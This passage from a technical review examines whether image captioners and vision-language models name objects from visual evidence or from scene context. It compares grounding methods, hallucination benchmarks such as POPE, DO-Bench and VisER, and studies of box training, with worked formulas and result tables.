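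POS-SCAN improved F1-loc about 40% as much as training with boxes did, without using any annotated locations. This is a larger share than Ma and colleagues' method achieved, although the two studies used different features and baselines.

SCAN's weights were worse than the captioner's own, and imitating them lowered F1-loc. Yet CIDEr rose by 1.7 points, almost as much as with annotated boxes (1.8). The random maps in VQA had a similar effect on accuracy. The paper gives one figure per setting, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that captions improved because the model attended to the right objects. The same doubt applies to the small caption gains of Liu and colleagues and of GVD, since neither paper compares correct boxes with wrong ones.

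Self-critical training raised CIDEr by nine to ten points in all four attention settings, but it lowered F1-loc in each. F1-loc fell most when attention was not trained and when it was trained with boxes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the CIDEr reward. Their explanation fits Rohrbach and colleagues' finding that hallucination rose after self-critical training.

The damage was smaller when the researchers added SCAN's matching score to the CIDEr reward. The model trained on POS-SCAN then reached an F1-loc of 18.4 and a CIDEr of 68.2, both higher than with CIDEr alone. When they used POS-SCAN's score instead of SCAN's, F1-loc was about the same (18.3), but CIDEr fell to 64.3. The researchers describe this as a dilemma, because POS-SCAN was better at finding objects but gave a worse reward for captions.

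### Training with the evidence hidden

In *Women also Snowboard*, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues changed what the model predicts when the evidence is missing and left its attention unchanged. The paper deals with captioning models that infer a person's gender from the surroundings, for instance by calling any snowboarder a "man". The labels "man" and "woman" come from human-written captions, so they reflect how people looked to the annotators.

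The captioner, called the Equalizer, has two extra losses. For the *appearance confusion loss*, the researchers fill the person's outline with the average colour of the image. The model should now have no reason to prefer either word, so the loss is the difference between their probabilities:

$$L_{\text{confusion}} = \left| p(\text{woman} \mid \text{person hidden}) - p(\text{man} \mid \text{person hidden}) \right| .$$

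If a snowboarder is hidden and the model still gives "man" a probability of 0.7 and "woman" 0.1, the loss is 0.6. To lower it, the model has to rely less on the snowboard and the snow.

The *confident loss* uses the original photograph. If the human caption contains "woman", the loss is

$$L_{\text{confident}} = \frac{p(\text{man})}{p(\text{woman}) + \epsilon} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a caption with "man", the two words change places. Suppose the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3. The loss is then 0.4, and the model could give more probability to "person" without increasing it, as long as the ratio between the other two stayed the same. A model that is unsure can therefore use a neutral word.

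The researchers trained the model on COCO photographs whose captions mention a man or a woman, but not both. About three quarters show men. They tested it on similar photographs and on a balanced set with 500 photographs of men and 500 of women. The error rate is the share of captions with the wrong gender word, and neutral words don't count as errors. The last two columns give pointing-game scores for "man" and "woman" on the balanced set, where the target is the person.

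| Training | Error, usual mix | Error, balanced | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 19.3% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 12.9% | 18.3% | 35.8% | 45.3% |
| Gender words weighted ten times | 13.6% | 16.3% | 39.9% | 49.8% |
| Confusion loss only | 12.4% | 17.4% | 40.4% | 47.8% |
| Confident loss only | 7.6% | 10.1% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Both losses (Equalizer) | 7.0% | 8.1% | 47.5% | 53.7% |

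The Equalizer made about half as many errors as the ordinary captioner on the usual mix and less than half as many on the balanced set. Balancing the training data alone hardly helped. Hendricks and colleagues suggest this was because the other objects in the photographs remained unbalanced, for example if most people with umbrellas were women.

Hiding the person helped, but most of the reduction in error rate came from the confident loss, which doesn't involve hiding the person. In a later version of the paper, the confusion loss alone did better, with error rates of 9.6% and 13.9%, but still did worse than the confident loss alone.

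#### Did the Equalizer rely more on the person?

The occlusion results are the best evidence of better grounding among these methods. The researchers blacked out one cell of a 10-by-10 grid at a time to find the most important part of the image. For the Equalizer, the most important cell lay on a person in 53.7% of cases, against 42.8% for the ordinary captioner and 21.3% for a randomly chosen point. It still lay elsewhere in almost half of the cases. These figures are for human captions, but the paper reports the same trend for the models' own.

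The error rate is harder to interpret because the Equalizer also used more neutral words.

| Word used | Women, ordinary | Women, Equalizer | Men, ordinary | Men, Equalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender | 46% | 57% | 75% | 59% |
| Wrong gender | 34% | 13% | 4% | 5% |
| Neutral | 20% | 30% | 21% | 36% |

For women, the model was right more often and wrong much less often, so it didn't just become more cautious. For men, it wrote "man" less often without making fewer mistakes. Caption quality fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3 on METEOR. Hendricks and colleagues suggest METEOR penalises "person" where the human captions have a gendered word.

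The later version breaks the errors down by object. The error rate fell from 30% to 18% in photographs with umbrellas and from 28% to 18% in kitchens, but rose from 7% to 11% in baseball photographs, where most of the people are men. The kitchen photographs showed nearly as many women as men (a ratio of 0.95), but the ordinary captioner's ratio was only 0.59. Its general preference for "man" must have mattered more there than any stereotyped link between kitchens and women.

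The researchers also captioned test photographs in which the people were hidden. They expected about as many male as female words, since the photographs gave no evidence of gender. The Equalizer still used male words about twice as often as female ones (a ratio of 1.98), compared with a ratio of 3.45 for the confident loss alone. Even a ratio of 1 wouldn't rule out reliance on context, because a model could write "man" for every photograph with a snowboard and "woman" for every photograph with an umbrella and still use both words equally often.

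The same idea would need some changes to work for "toothbrush." "Man" and "woman" are natural alternatives, so the model can give them equal probability when the person is hidden. When a toothbrush is hidden, the right caption usually doesn't mention one, so the loss would have to lower the word's probability. The researchers would also have to decide how much the sink may influence the prediction when the toothbrush is visible but tiny.

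### Changing which objects appear together

If captioners learn from their training data that toothbrushes come with sinks, another approach is to change the data. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, did this without collecting or editing any photographs. They gave the captioner an extra input, a list of the objects in the image, with each label converted to a vector and added to the region vectors. The list came from COCO's annotations during training and from an object detector during testing.

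They then replaced objects in both the caption and the list. For our bathroom photograph, the caption might become "a sink with a giraffe next to it", and "giraffe" would replace "toothbrush" in the list. The region vectors would still show a toothbrush. They chose at random, with equal probability, whether to give the model the original caption or an altered one. They also removed adjectives from the altered captions, since a word such as "small" might not suit the new object.

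The researchers tried several ways of choosing the replacement. With uniform sampling, every object is equally likely. Another way favours rare pairs. If $M_{ik}$ is the number of times objects $i$ and $k$ appear together, the chance of choosing $k$ as the new partner for $i$ is

$$P(k \mid i) \propto \frac{1}{M_{ik}} .$$

If the training set contains 200 pairs of a sink and a toothbrush but only 2 of a sink and a giraffe, the giraffe is 100 times as likely to be chosen as the toothbrush. A third version updates the counts after every replacement, so that the rare pairs don't become too common.

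The table gives results on the usual COCO split for Up-Down and Attention on Attention (AoA), a transformer captioner. The altered captions in the table come from the version that updates its counts.

| Captioner and training | Hallucinating captions, ordinary | Plus labels | Plus labels and altered captions | CIDEr, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down, standard | 10.1% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 108.4, 112.7, 110.7 |
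| AoA, standard | 9.1% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 111.0, 110.0, 111.3 |
| Up-Down, self-critical | 11.9% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 121.5, 124.7, 125.2 |
| AoA, self-critical | 9.6% | 7.8% | 7.0% | 127.2, 119.6, 116.0 |

Hallucination fell in all four cases, by about a quarter to a half. Most of the reduction came from the labels. For Up-Down with standard training, the labels account for 3.7 of the 4.2 points and the altered captions for the other 0.5. CIDEr rose or stayed about the same in three cases, but fell 11 points for AoA with self-critical training.

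CHAIR favors this method because it checks the same 80 categories that the labels cover. The captioner therefore receives a detector's prediction of almost exactly what CHAIR checks. When Biten and colleagues replaced the detector's labels with the true ones, the rate for Up-Down with altered captions fell further, from 5.9% to 3.6%, so some of the remaining errors came from the detector.

#### Less context, but also less image

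The altered captions weaken the link between sinks and toothbrushes, but they also train the model to rely on the label over the picture. Nothing in the region vectors supports "giraffe", so the model can only predict the word correctly by using the list.

Biten and colleagues confirmed this shift by removing one input at a time. Without the visual features, the Up-Down model with labels hallucinated an object in 35.8% of captions when trained on the original captions, but in 20.2% when trained with altered captions, so the second model made much better use of the labels alone. Without the labels, the second model did slightly worse than the first (9.8% against 9.2%). They conclude that their training reduces the dependence on visual features.

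Whether this counts as better grounding depends on the detector. If the detector lists a toothbrush because it has found the bristles, the word "toothbrush" still depends on the right part of the image, though indirectly. If the detector relies on the sink, the captioner repeats the mistake. The paper has no location score or occlusion test that could tell these cases apart.

### Which methods improved location, and which improved the words?

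The table compares each method with standard training on one main result. The scores come from different datasets and models, so only the change within a row is meaningful. A dash means the paper doesn't report that figure.

| Method | Extra information | Location | Wrong words | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention loss of Liu and colleagues | Boxes | Correctness 0.52 → 0.58 | – | BLEU-4 20.1 → 21.0 |
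| GVD | Boxes | F1-loc 11.7 → 22.2 | – | CIDEr 60.1 → 62.3 |
| Rebuilding the caption | None | F1-loc 11.8 → 13.5 | – | CIDEr 59.6 → 61.4 |
| POS-SCAN | Matching model | F1-loc 14.7 → 18.0 | – | CIDEr 57.1 → 58.0 |
| Equalizer | Masks of people | Occlusion hits 42.8% → 53.7% | Wrong gender 12.8% → 7.0% | METEOR 25.2 → 24.3 |
| Labels and altered captions | Object labels | – | Hallucinating captions 10.1% → 5.9% | CIDEr 108.4 → 110.7 |

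The four methods that train attention improved location without making the captions worse. None of their papers reports hallucination, but Ma and colleagues' results allow the same kind of rough estimate as GVD's. Dividing F1-all by F1-loc, both calculated per caption, suggests that about 41% of object words were correct with ordinary training, 42% after rebuilding the caption and 43% after training on boxes. By this estimate, the choice of words barely changed even where the location score doubled.

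This difference between the methods makes sense given what their losses measure. As with attention supervision in VQA, an attention loss doesn't directly change the layers after attention. The Equalizer's losses and the losses on altered captions score the words themselves in cases where the familiar association gives the wrong answer, so a captioner can't satisfy them just by moving its attention.

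## Do current vision-language models still name objects from context?

Yes, several VLMs from 2024 and 2025 report an absent object more often when it usually appears with something in the picture. There is much less evidence about objects that are present. Removing a present object's visual tokens usually stops a VLM from naming it, but the researchers who showed this chose images where the model needed to see the object to name it. We can't use their results to estimate how often a VLM correctly names an object from context alone.

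### How often do models report absent objects?

The most common test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). It uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes a version with 500 images and six questions for each. Three of the six are about objects in the image and three are about absent ones, according to *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

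POPE chooses the absent objects in three ways. The random setting picks any absent object, and the popular setting picks absent objects that are common in the dataset. The adversarial setting picks the absent objects that most often occur with the objects in the image. For a bathroom with a sink but no toothbrush, the random setting might pick a giraffe, while the adversarial setting would probably pick a toothbrush.

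We can estimate the effect of familiar pairings by comparing the same model across the three settings. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested five open models in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" when asked about an absent object. The random and popular figures are approximate because we calculated them from the reductions the paper reports for a later experiment.

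| Model | Released | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2024 | – | 3% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 2024 | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2025 | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| InternVL3-14B | 2025 | 3% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2025 | – | 6% | 8% |

For the three models with random, popular and adversarial figures, the adversarial rate is roughly four times the random rate. Some of this gap comes from how common the objects are, since the popular rate is also higher than the random rate. But the adversarial rate is about 1.5 to 2 times the popular rate, which suggests that how often objects appear together also matters.

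Missing labels may explain part of the remaining difference. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* that COCO's annotations leave out some objects. An unlabelled toothbrush is more likely to be near a sink than anywhere else, so a few of the answers marked wrong in the adversarial setting may be correct.

Vision-language models also name absent objects in captions. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six open models describe 5,000 COCO photographs and used CHAIR's method to check the objects they named. About 26% of the objects named by InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, were absent, compared with 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 15% for the newer Gemma-4-E4B. These figures depend on COCO's labels, and they don't show whether an error came from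 context or from misreading the image.

Asking a model whether the objects in its own caption are in the image doesn't reliably reveal its mistakes. *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLaVA 1.5, using equal numbers of present and absent objects from the model's captions. The reported scores imply that the 7B version said "yes" to about 97% of the present objects, but also to 61% of the absent ones.

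Like CHAIR, POPE can't detect a correct answer that rests on the wrong evidence.

### Is the object hard to see, or is the text misleading?

A model can fail to report a toothbrush because it can't make out the toothbrush, or because something else in its input makes one seem unlikely. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes by varying the visual evidence and the text independently.

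They used an image generator to make 124 everyday scenes, each containing an object that doesn't belong there. They then edited an expected object out of each scene. For example, a bathroom might contain a trumpet but no toothbrush.

Each scene has ten questions. Four ask about the odd object in the full scene, and four ask about the removed object. In each group of four, one question is neutral and the other three follow statements of increasing certainty. For the odd object, these statements begin "I suspect", "I believe" and "I am certain", and claim that the object isn't in the image. The last two questions come with closer views of the odd object, one with its immediate neighbours and one on its own.

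*PerceptionAbility* is 100 minus the average percentage of wrong "no" answers in the two close views. *PriorRobust* measures how well a model resists the statements. If $e_0, \dots, e_3$ are the error rates from the neutral question to the most certain statement, the average error is

$$E = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{e_0}{2} + e_1 + e_2 + \frac{e_3}{2}\right),$$

and PriorRobust is 100 minus the mean of $E$ for the two objects, in per cent. With error rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, $E$ is about 32%.

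The table shows some of the models. "Found" is the share of questions about the odd object that the model answered correctly, and "precision" is the share of its "yes" answers that were correct. Both figures combine all the conditions.

| Model | Released | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust | Found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2023 | 67.9 | 21.8 | 37.5% | 47.6% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 2024 | 87.9 | 63.8 | 59.9% | 95.8% |
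| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2025 | 89.1 | 53.4 | 44.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 81.1 | 61.6 | 60.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 87.5 | 84.6 | 80.5% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 88.7 | 81.5 | 82.0% | 95.2% |

The closed models (the last three) did much better than LLaVA 1.5 but still missed the out-of-place object in 8% to 19% of the questions. Their makers have since released newer models. The precision figures are only roughly comparable because, judging from the reported scores, the proportion of questions about objects that were in the image varied from 60% to 67% between models.

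PriorRobust isn't a good measure of reliance on the scene. A model that changes its answer after "I am certain there is no trumpet" is accepting a false claim from the user, which is different from inferring a toothbrush from a sink. The neutral question about the removed object is much closer to our problem, but it makes up only a twelfth of the score. The score also depends on how the statements are worded. A different set raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score from 62 to 73, although the ranking of the models changed little.

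Most models missed fewer odd objects in the close views. Wang and colleagues interpret this as better use of the visual evidence, but cropping both makes the object more prominent and removes its surroundings. Showing the same object at the same size in a place where it belongs could separate these effects.

Because the images are artificial, the researchers checked whether visible editing marks were linked to wrong "yes" answers and found no statistically significant link. They saw the same trends in a small test with 50 real photographs.

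### Does a word rest on the image or on the preceding text?

VisER combines two measures to score each object word in a caption after a VLM has generated it. *Visual Evidence* checks whether the image tokens contain evidence for that particular object, and *Visual Reliance* compares how strongly the image and the preceding text support the word.

Both measures use the *logit lens*, which passes the internal vector of an image token through the model's output layer, as if the model were about to write a word at that point. This gives a probability $p_i(o)$ for the object word $o$ at each image token $i$. The sum over all image tokens is $M(o)$. Visual Evidence is then

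$$VE(o) = \text{sim}(h_{\text{ctx}}, h_o)\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{M(o)}{\tau}\right).$$

$h_{\text{ctx}}$ is the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt, and $h_o$ is its vector at the object word. Their similarity is high when the object fits the picture as a whole. The function $\sigma$ is 0.5 when no image token suggests the object and approaches 1 as the evidence grows. The constant $\tau$ is the average evidence in a separate set of images.

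Suppose "toothbrush" fits a bathroom scene with a similarity of 0.6. If there is no evidence of a toothbrush in any image token, the word's Visual Evidence is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the evidence is twice the average, it is 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.53. A word that only fits the scene still gets more than half the score it would get with good evidence.

Visual Reliance is

$$VR(o) = \frac{S_{\text{img}}(o)}{S_{\text{img}}(o) + S_{\text{text}}(o)} .$$

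$S_{\text{img}}$ is the average similarity between the object word's vector and those of the image tokens, with more weight on tokens that suggest the object. $S_{\text{text}}$ is the average similarity between the object word and up to ten of the most similar words earlier in the caption. If $S_{\text{img}}$ is 0.6 and $S_{\text{text}}$ is 0.4, Visual Reliance is 0.6. The final score is a weighted average of the two measures.

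In one of the paper's examples, a bathroom caption mentions toothbrushes that aren't in the picture. The word fitted the room well, but its Visual Reliance was low. In another, a model mentioned a ski in a skateboarding picture. Poles and body motion gave the word a high Visual Reliance, but its Visual Evidence was low because little in the image pointed to a ski.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested VisER on eight open models, including five from 2023 and the two newest, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025. On COCO, VisER gave a present object a higher score than a hallucinated one 80% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat the best earlier method on every model, by 5 to 6 points on the two newest.

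These results show that VisER can often distinguish present objects from absent ones, but not that it can identify why a model named a present object. The evaluation counts every word for a present object as grounded. If a model correctly wrote "toothbrush" because of the sink, and VisER gave the word a low score, the evaluation would count that score as an error.

It's also unclear how much VisER depends on the image. Replacing the photograph with a blank image but keeping the caption lowered the figure from 86% to 71% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 84% to 62% for the 13B version. A blank image contains no evidence of any object, so some of VisER's success must come from the text.

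#### Late words are more often wrong

The position of a word in the caption might explain part of this. Hallucinated objects tend to appear later in a caption, so a detector can find many of them by flagging late words, without using the image. Chen and colleagues compared this rule with seven detection methods, not including VisER. Averaged over six models, word position distinguished present from absent objects 79.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the best method. The gap was larger for newer models. The figures were 73.9% and 79.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 72.2% and 80.2% for Gemma-4-E4B.

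The researchers tested whether the methods were using a word's position by deleting the sentences before an object word and recomputing its score. In a second test, they replaced those sentences with ones that didn't describe the image. Both changes remove the earlier description, but only deletion moves the word earlier in the text. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the change in score for two methods based on attention weights, and 67% for GLSim, which uses the same similarity to the whole scene as Visual Evidence.

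Visual Reliance could have a similar weakness, since a longer caption has more words that might resemble the object and raise $S_{\text{text}}$. Testing VisER with the preceding sentences replaced would show how large this effect is.

Position in the caption also stops being useful when the order of the description changes. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated earlier in its captions, and the two attention methods did little better than chance.

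Another of their tests identifies hallucinations that a model can produce from the preceding text alone. They replaced the photograph with a grey image, kept the words before the hallucinated object, and checked whether the model still predicted it. The methods that use a model's internal vectors or attention were clearly better than simple measures of word probability at detecting these text-based errors, but not errors that changed with the image. These methods may therefore be less useful for detecting a hallucinated toothbrush that a model inferred from a visible sink.

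### Can one switch off the parts that cause wrong answers?

In their study of five VLMs, Liu, Zhong and colleagues used *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's computation from one run into another. They first ran the model normally on an image and a POPE question, then ran it again with enough noise added to the visual tokens to bring accuracy close to 50%. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but replaced the output of one component (the attention or feed-forward part of a layer) with its output from the normal run.

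Let $\Delta$ be the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The effect of the component is

$$IE = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}} .$$

If $\Delta$ is −0.5 in the noisy run and 1.0 with the component restored, the component's effect is 1.5 in favour of the correct answer.

The researchers did this for 1,000 adversarial questions per model. Components with a clearly larger effect when the model answered correctly form the "grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect when it hallucinated form the "hallucination pathway". Together, the pathways contained 26 to 48 components, depending on the model.

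When a model hallucinated, restoring its grounding components usually pushed it towards the wrong answer. The paper suggests that a language bias had redirected these components. But the two runs used the same question and differed only in their visual tokens, so the restored information must have depended on the image. If the model wrongly reported a toothbrush, for example, that information could have come from a sink in the image, or from a comb that the model mistook for a toothbrush. The "grounding pathway" may therefore carry any visual information that affects the answer, including contextual cues.

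#### What the 76% reduction means

The researchers then weakened the hallucination pathway by multiplying the output of its components by 0.25 or 0.5. For LLaVA-1.6, they weakened only the ten strongest components. Wrong "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two points. The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other two if half of the questions are about objects that are in the image, as in POPE.

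| Model | Wrong "yes", absent objects | Accuracy | Correct "yes", present objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 82% → 80% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 88% → 74% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 92% → 85% |

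The 76% reduction is for Llama-3.2-Vision, which gave far fewer wrong "yes" answers but missed more objects that were there, and its total number of errors hardly changed. The other models show the same pattern. Weakening these components seems to have made the models more likely to answer "no", not better at telling present objects from absent ones.

A useful control would be to leave the model unchanged but require a higher probability before counting an answer as "yes". If this produced the same trade-off, the intervention would only have made the model more cautious. Some of the lost "yes" answers may also have been correct but ungrounded, with the model relying on the sink to report a real toothbrush. Painting out each object before the intervention would show whether the answer had depended on it.

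The choice of components mattered. Weakening the same number of random components slightly increased wrong "yes" answers on the three models tested, and switching off the grounding pathway cut accuracy to about 50% on all five models. The targeted intervention also reduced wrong answers about absent objects on another benchmark, AMBER, by 10% to 42% for four of the five models.

The two largest reductions may be slightly too high. The paper reports measuring them on 400 questions that it hadn't used to choose the settings, but 400 questions can't produce accuracies of 84.6% or 86.4%. A set of 500 could, and it might include the 100 questions used to choose the settings.

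### What about objects that are present?

The studies so far deal mainly with absent objects or with objects that a model misses.

Neo and colleagues' token-replacement experiment on LLaVA 1.5 comes closest to testing the words a model gets right. Replacing an object's tokens and the adjacent ones removed 72% of the correct mentions from the model's descriptions, but when they asked directly whether the object was there, only 51% of the correct "yes" answers changed. Replacing only the object's own tokens removed 33% of the mentions and changed 15% of the answers. The effect was larger in LLaVA-Phi, a related model, where replacing the object's tokens and the adjacent ones removed 83% of the mentions and changed 86% of the "yes" answers.

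The direct question names the object, which may make LLaVA 1.5 more likely to answer "yes". This fits its tendency to confirm objects it had hallucinated. A yes-or-no test can therefore produce different grounding results than captioning, even for the same model and images.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B (2025), asking the models to list the objects in each image. InternVL3.5 named the target object 83% of the time with all image tokens intact, 33% when the researchers replaced the object's tokens, and 21% when they also replaced the tokens up to two positions around it. Replacing a similar number of random tokens hardly changed the result. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 58%, 19% and 11%. Both models depended on the object's part of the image, though some information about the object may have reached other tokens.

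But both studies excluded images on which the model could name the object from context alone. Like Neo and colleagues, Schaumlöffel and colleagues first hid each object, in their case by painting it out with realistic background, and dropped the image if the model still named it. This makes sense for studying how a model processes an object it needs to see, but it removes many of the cases that interest us.

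We can't tell how common these cases are from the number of excluded images. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept 2,248 of 6,403 objects, but they also dropped objects that a model had never recognised, and kept only those that passed the test for all three models. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) extended this kind of experiment to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but measured localisation and spatial relations rather than whether the model still named the object.

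One could estimate how often a model names a toothbrush from context by painting out the toothbrush in photographs the model captioned correctly, then checking whether it still predicts "toothbrush" after the same preceding words. Repeating the test with a grey image, as Chen and colleagues did for hallucinated words, would show whether the text alone is enough to predict the word.

Suppose a model correctly writes "toothbrush" in 100 cases, still writes it in 40 of them when the toothbrush is removed from the picture, and writes it in 25 of those 40 when given the grey image. The text alone is then enough to produce the word in 25 cases, and the other 15 need something else in the picture, such as the sink. The model may still have used the toothbrush when it was visible, but it would have written the word in those 40 cases without it.

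The scenes in *DO-Bench* could provide another test. The researchers edited the expected object out of complete pictures and asked about it only in the edited versions. Asking the same neutral question about the original pictures would show how many correct "yes" answers stay "yes" after the object is removed.

### What can't outsiders test on closed models?

Outside researchers can remove an object from a photograph and check whether a closed model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 still names it. They can't replace the model's visual tokens, read its internal vectors, compute gradients or weaken individual components, which rules out VisER, activation patching and the attribution methods used on older captioners. If the model names a toothbrush that they edited out, they can't trace the word through the model's computation.

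Even the editing test is less precise. Testers need the model's word probabilities to measure how much the probability of "toothbrush" falls, and they need a way to make the model continue a given caption to keep the preceding words fixed. If a provider offers neither, testers have to generate many captions and count how often the word appears, and the earlier words may change along with the image.

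Outsiders also can't create a robust split for a closed model, because they don't control its training data and usually don't know which objects appeared together in it. They can show the model a toothbrush beside a skateboard, but they can't be sure the pairing is new to it. The same is true of many open models, whose developers publish the parameters but not all of the training images.

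## Does making current models localise objects reduce wrongly named ones?

Training a VLM to draw boxes makes it much better at locating objects, but has hardly changed how often models name absent objects in captions. Methods that intervene while a model generates a caption, or check the caption afterwards, remove more mentions of absent objects, but also remove some correct ones. None of these results shows that a model relies more on the object itself when it names the object correctly.

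### How a model writes a box

Many VLMs output boxes as ordinary text. A caption might read "a toothbrush [0.62, 0.40, 0.70, 0.58]", where the numbers give the box's left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the image's width and height. A point needs only two numbers. For a mask, a model can output a special token and pass its internal vector for that token to a second network, which draws the outline.

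The model learns this from captions that already contain boxes. If the box follows the word, the loss for the two together is

$$-\ln p(\text{word}) - \ln p(\text{box} \mid \text{word}) ,$$

where both probabilities also depend on the image and the preceding text. Suppose the model gives "toothbrush" a probability of 0.6 and the correct box a probability of 0.1. The loss is 0.51 + 2.30 = 2.81. If training raises the probability of the box to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.20, although the model chooses the word exactly as before. It can write "toothbrush" because of the sink and only then look for the toothbrush.

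The model uses the same parameters to locate an object and to name it, so training it to predict boxes might also improve the features it uses for naming, but the loss can fall without this improvement. If the model writes the box first, the name can depend on the box, but the model can still choose the name from the surroundings, such as a sink.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*. They put 994 questions about objects in photographs to 12 VLMs and scored the answers and the boxes separately. The table shows four of the models.

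| Model | Answer first: correct answers | Answer first: correct boxes | Box first: correct answers | Box first: correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 9.8% | 59.4% | 4.1% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0% | 47.2% | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% | 64.3% | 52.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8% | 39.6% | 9.6% | 75.4% |

When Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered before giving a box, at least 35% of its responses had a correct answer but a wrong box. It may have recognised the object but written the wrong coordinates, so this doesn't prove that it used the wrong evidence. When it gave the box first, its boxes were more accurate but its answers were much less accurate. The drop was so large that the model probably often failed to give a usable answer, rather than got worse at recognising what was in the image.

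*GAVEL* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to find and box errors in captions, reports a similar split, in which a model may identify the erroneous phrase but draw an imprecise box, or draw a plausible box but get part of the explanation wrong.

### Do models trained on boxes hallucinate less?

Several groups had claimed that training models to localise objects reduces wrongly named ones, mostly from results on yes-or-no questions. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) tested this claim by training the same vision-language models with and without bounding boxes. The experiments used three language models (Llama 3, Phi-3 and Vicuna), and Vicuna was tested with two different ways of connecting it to the image encoder.

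The basic training mixture contained 400,000 short COCO captions, 23,000 long captions and 170,000 yes-or-no questions. The researchers added one or both of two kinds of box data. The first was 640,000 *referring expressions*, where the model must draw a box around a described region or describe the region inside a given box. The second was 150,000 *grounded captions* from Flickr30k Entities, with box coordinates written into the sentence.

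The models did learn to localise. After training on referring expressions alone, the three main models drew a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 for 62% to 67% of the descriptions in a standard test. After training on both kinds of data, they did so for 72% to 74%.

Their captions barely changed. The table gives the share of named objects that weren't in the image, measured with a version of CHAIR that matches words by meaning. Objects365 is a dataset with 365 kinds of object, and its images weren't part of the training.

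| Language model | COCO, no boxes | COCO, both kinds | Objects365, no boxes | Objects365, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3.8% | 3.6% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 3.6% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Vicuna, second version | 4.7% | 5.2% | 15.8% | 16.7% |

The largest improvement was two points, for Llama 3 on Objects365, and the second version of Vicuna got slightly worse on both datasets. The models therefore drew better boxes around objects without consistently naming fewer absent ones.

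On POPE's yes-or-no questions, adding only referring expressions raised accuracy in the adversarial setting in all 12 comparisons (four models on three sets of questions), by 3.1 points on average. In this setting, the absent objects are ones that often appear with the visible ones. In the random setting, accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons, by 3.7 points on average. Geigle and colleagues see no consistent improvement, which is true of overall accuracy but not of the adversarial setting.

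The models may just have become more likely to answer "no", or they may rely less on familiar pairings. We can't tell from accuracy which explanation is right. The same two explanations were possible when Liu, Zhong and colleagues weakened parts of their models.

#### Forcing the model to write boxes

Geigle and colleagues also had the trained models include bounding boxes in their captions. On Objects365, the share of named objects that were absent from the image fell by 1.1 percentage points on average, but each caption also named about 0.25 fewer objects. On COCO, the average share hardly changed, although the captions again covered fewer of the objects present. The small gain on Objects365 may therefore come partly from naming fewer objects.

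Drawing boxes didn't stop one model from naming objects that weren't there. For a painting of a vase and oranges, it mentioned a woman and drew a box for her. For another picture, it wrote "two elephants" and correctly boxed both animals, but one was a rhinoceros. A score that checks only location would count the rhinoceros's box as a success.

The researchers trained on less data than most VLM developers do, and they say a benefit might appear at a larger scale. Their results are therefore good evidence that box training doesn't automatically reduce hallucination, but not that it never can.

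### Does it help to learn when there is nothing to box?

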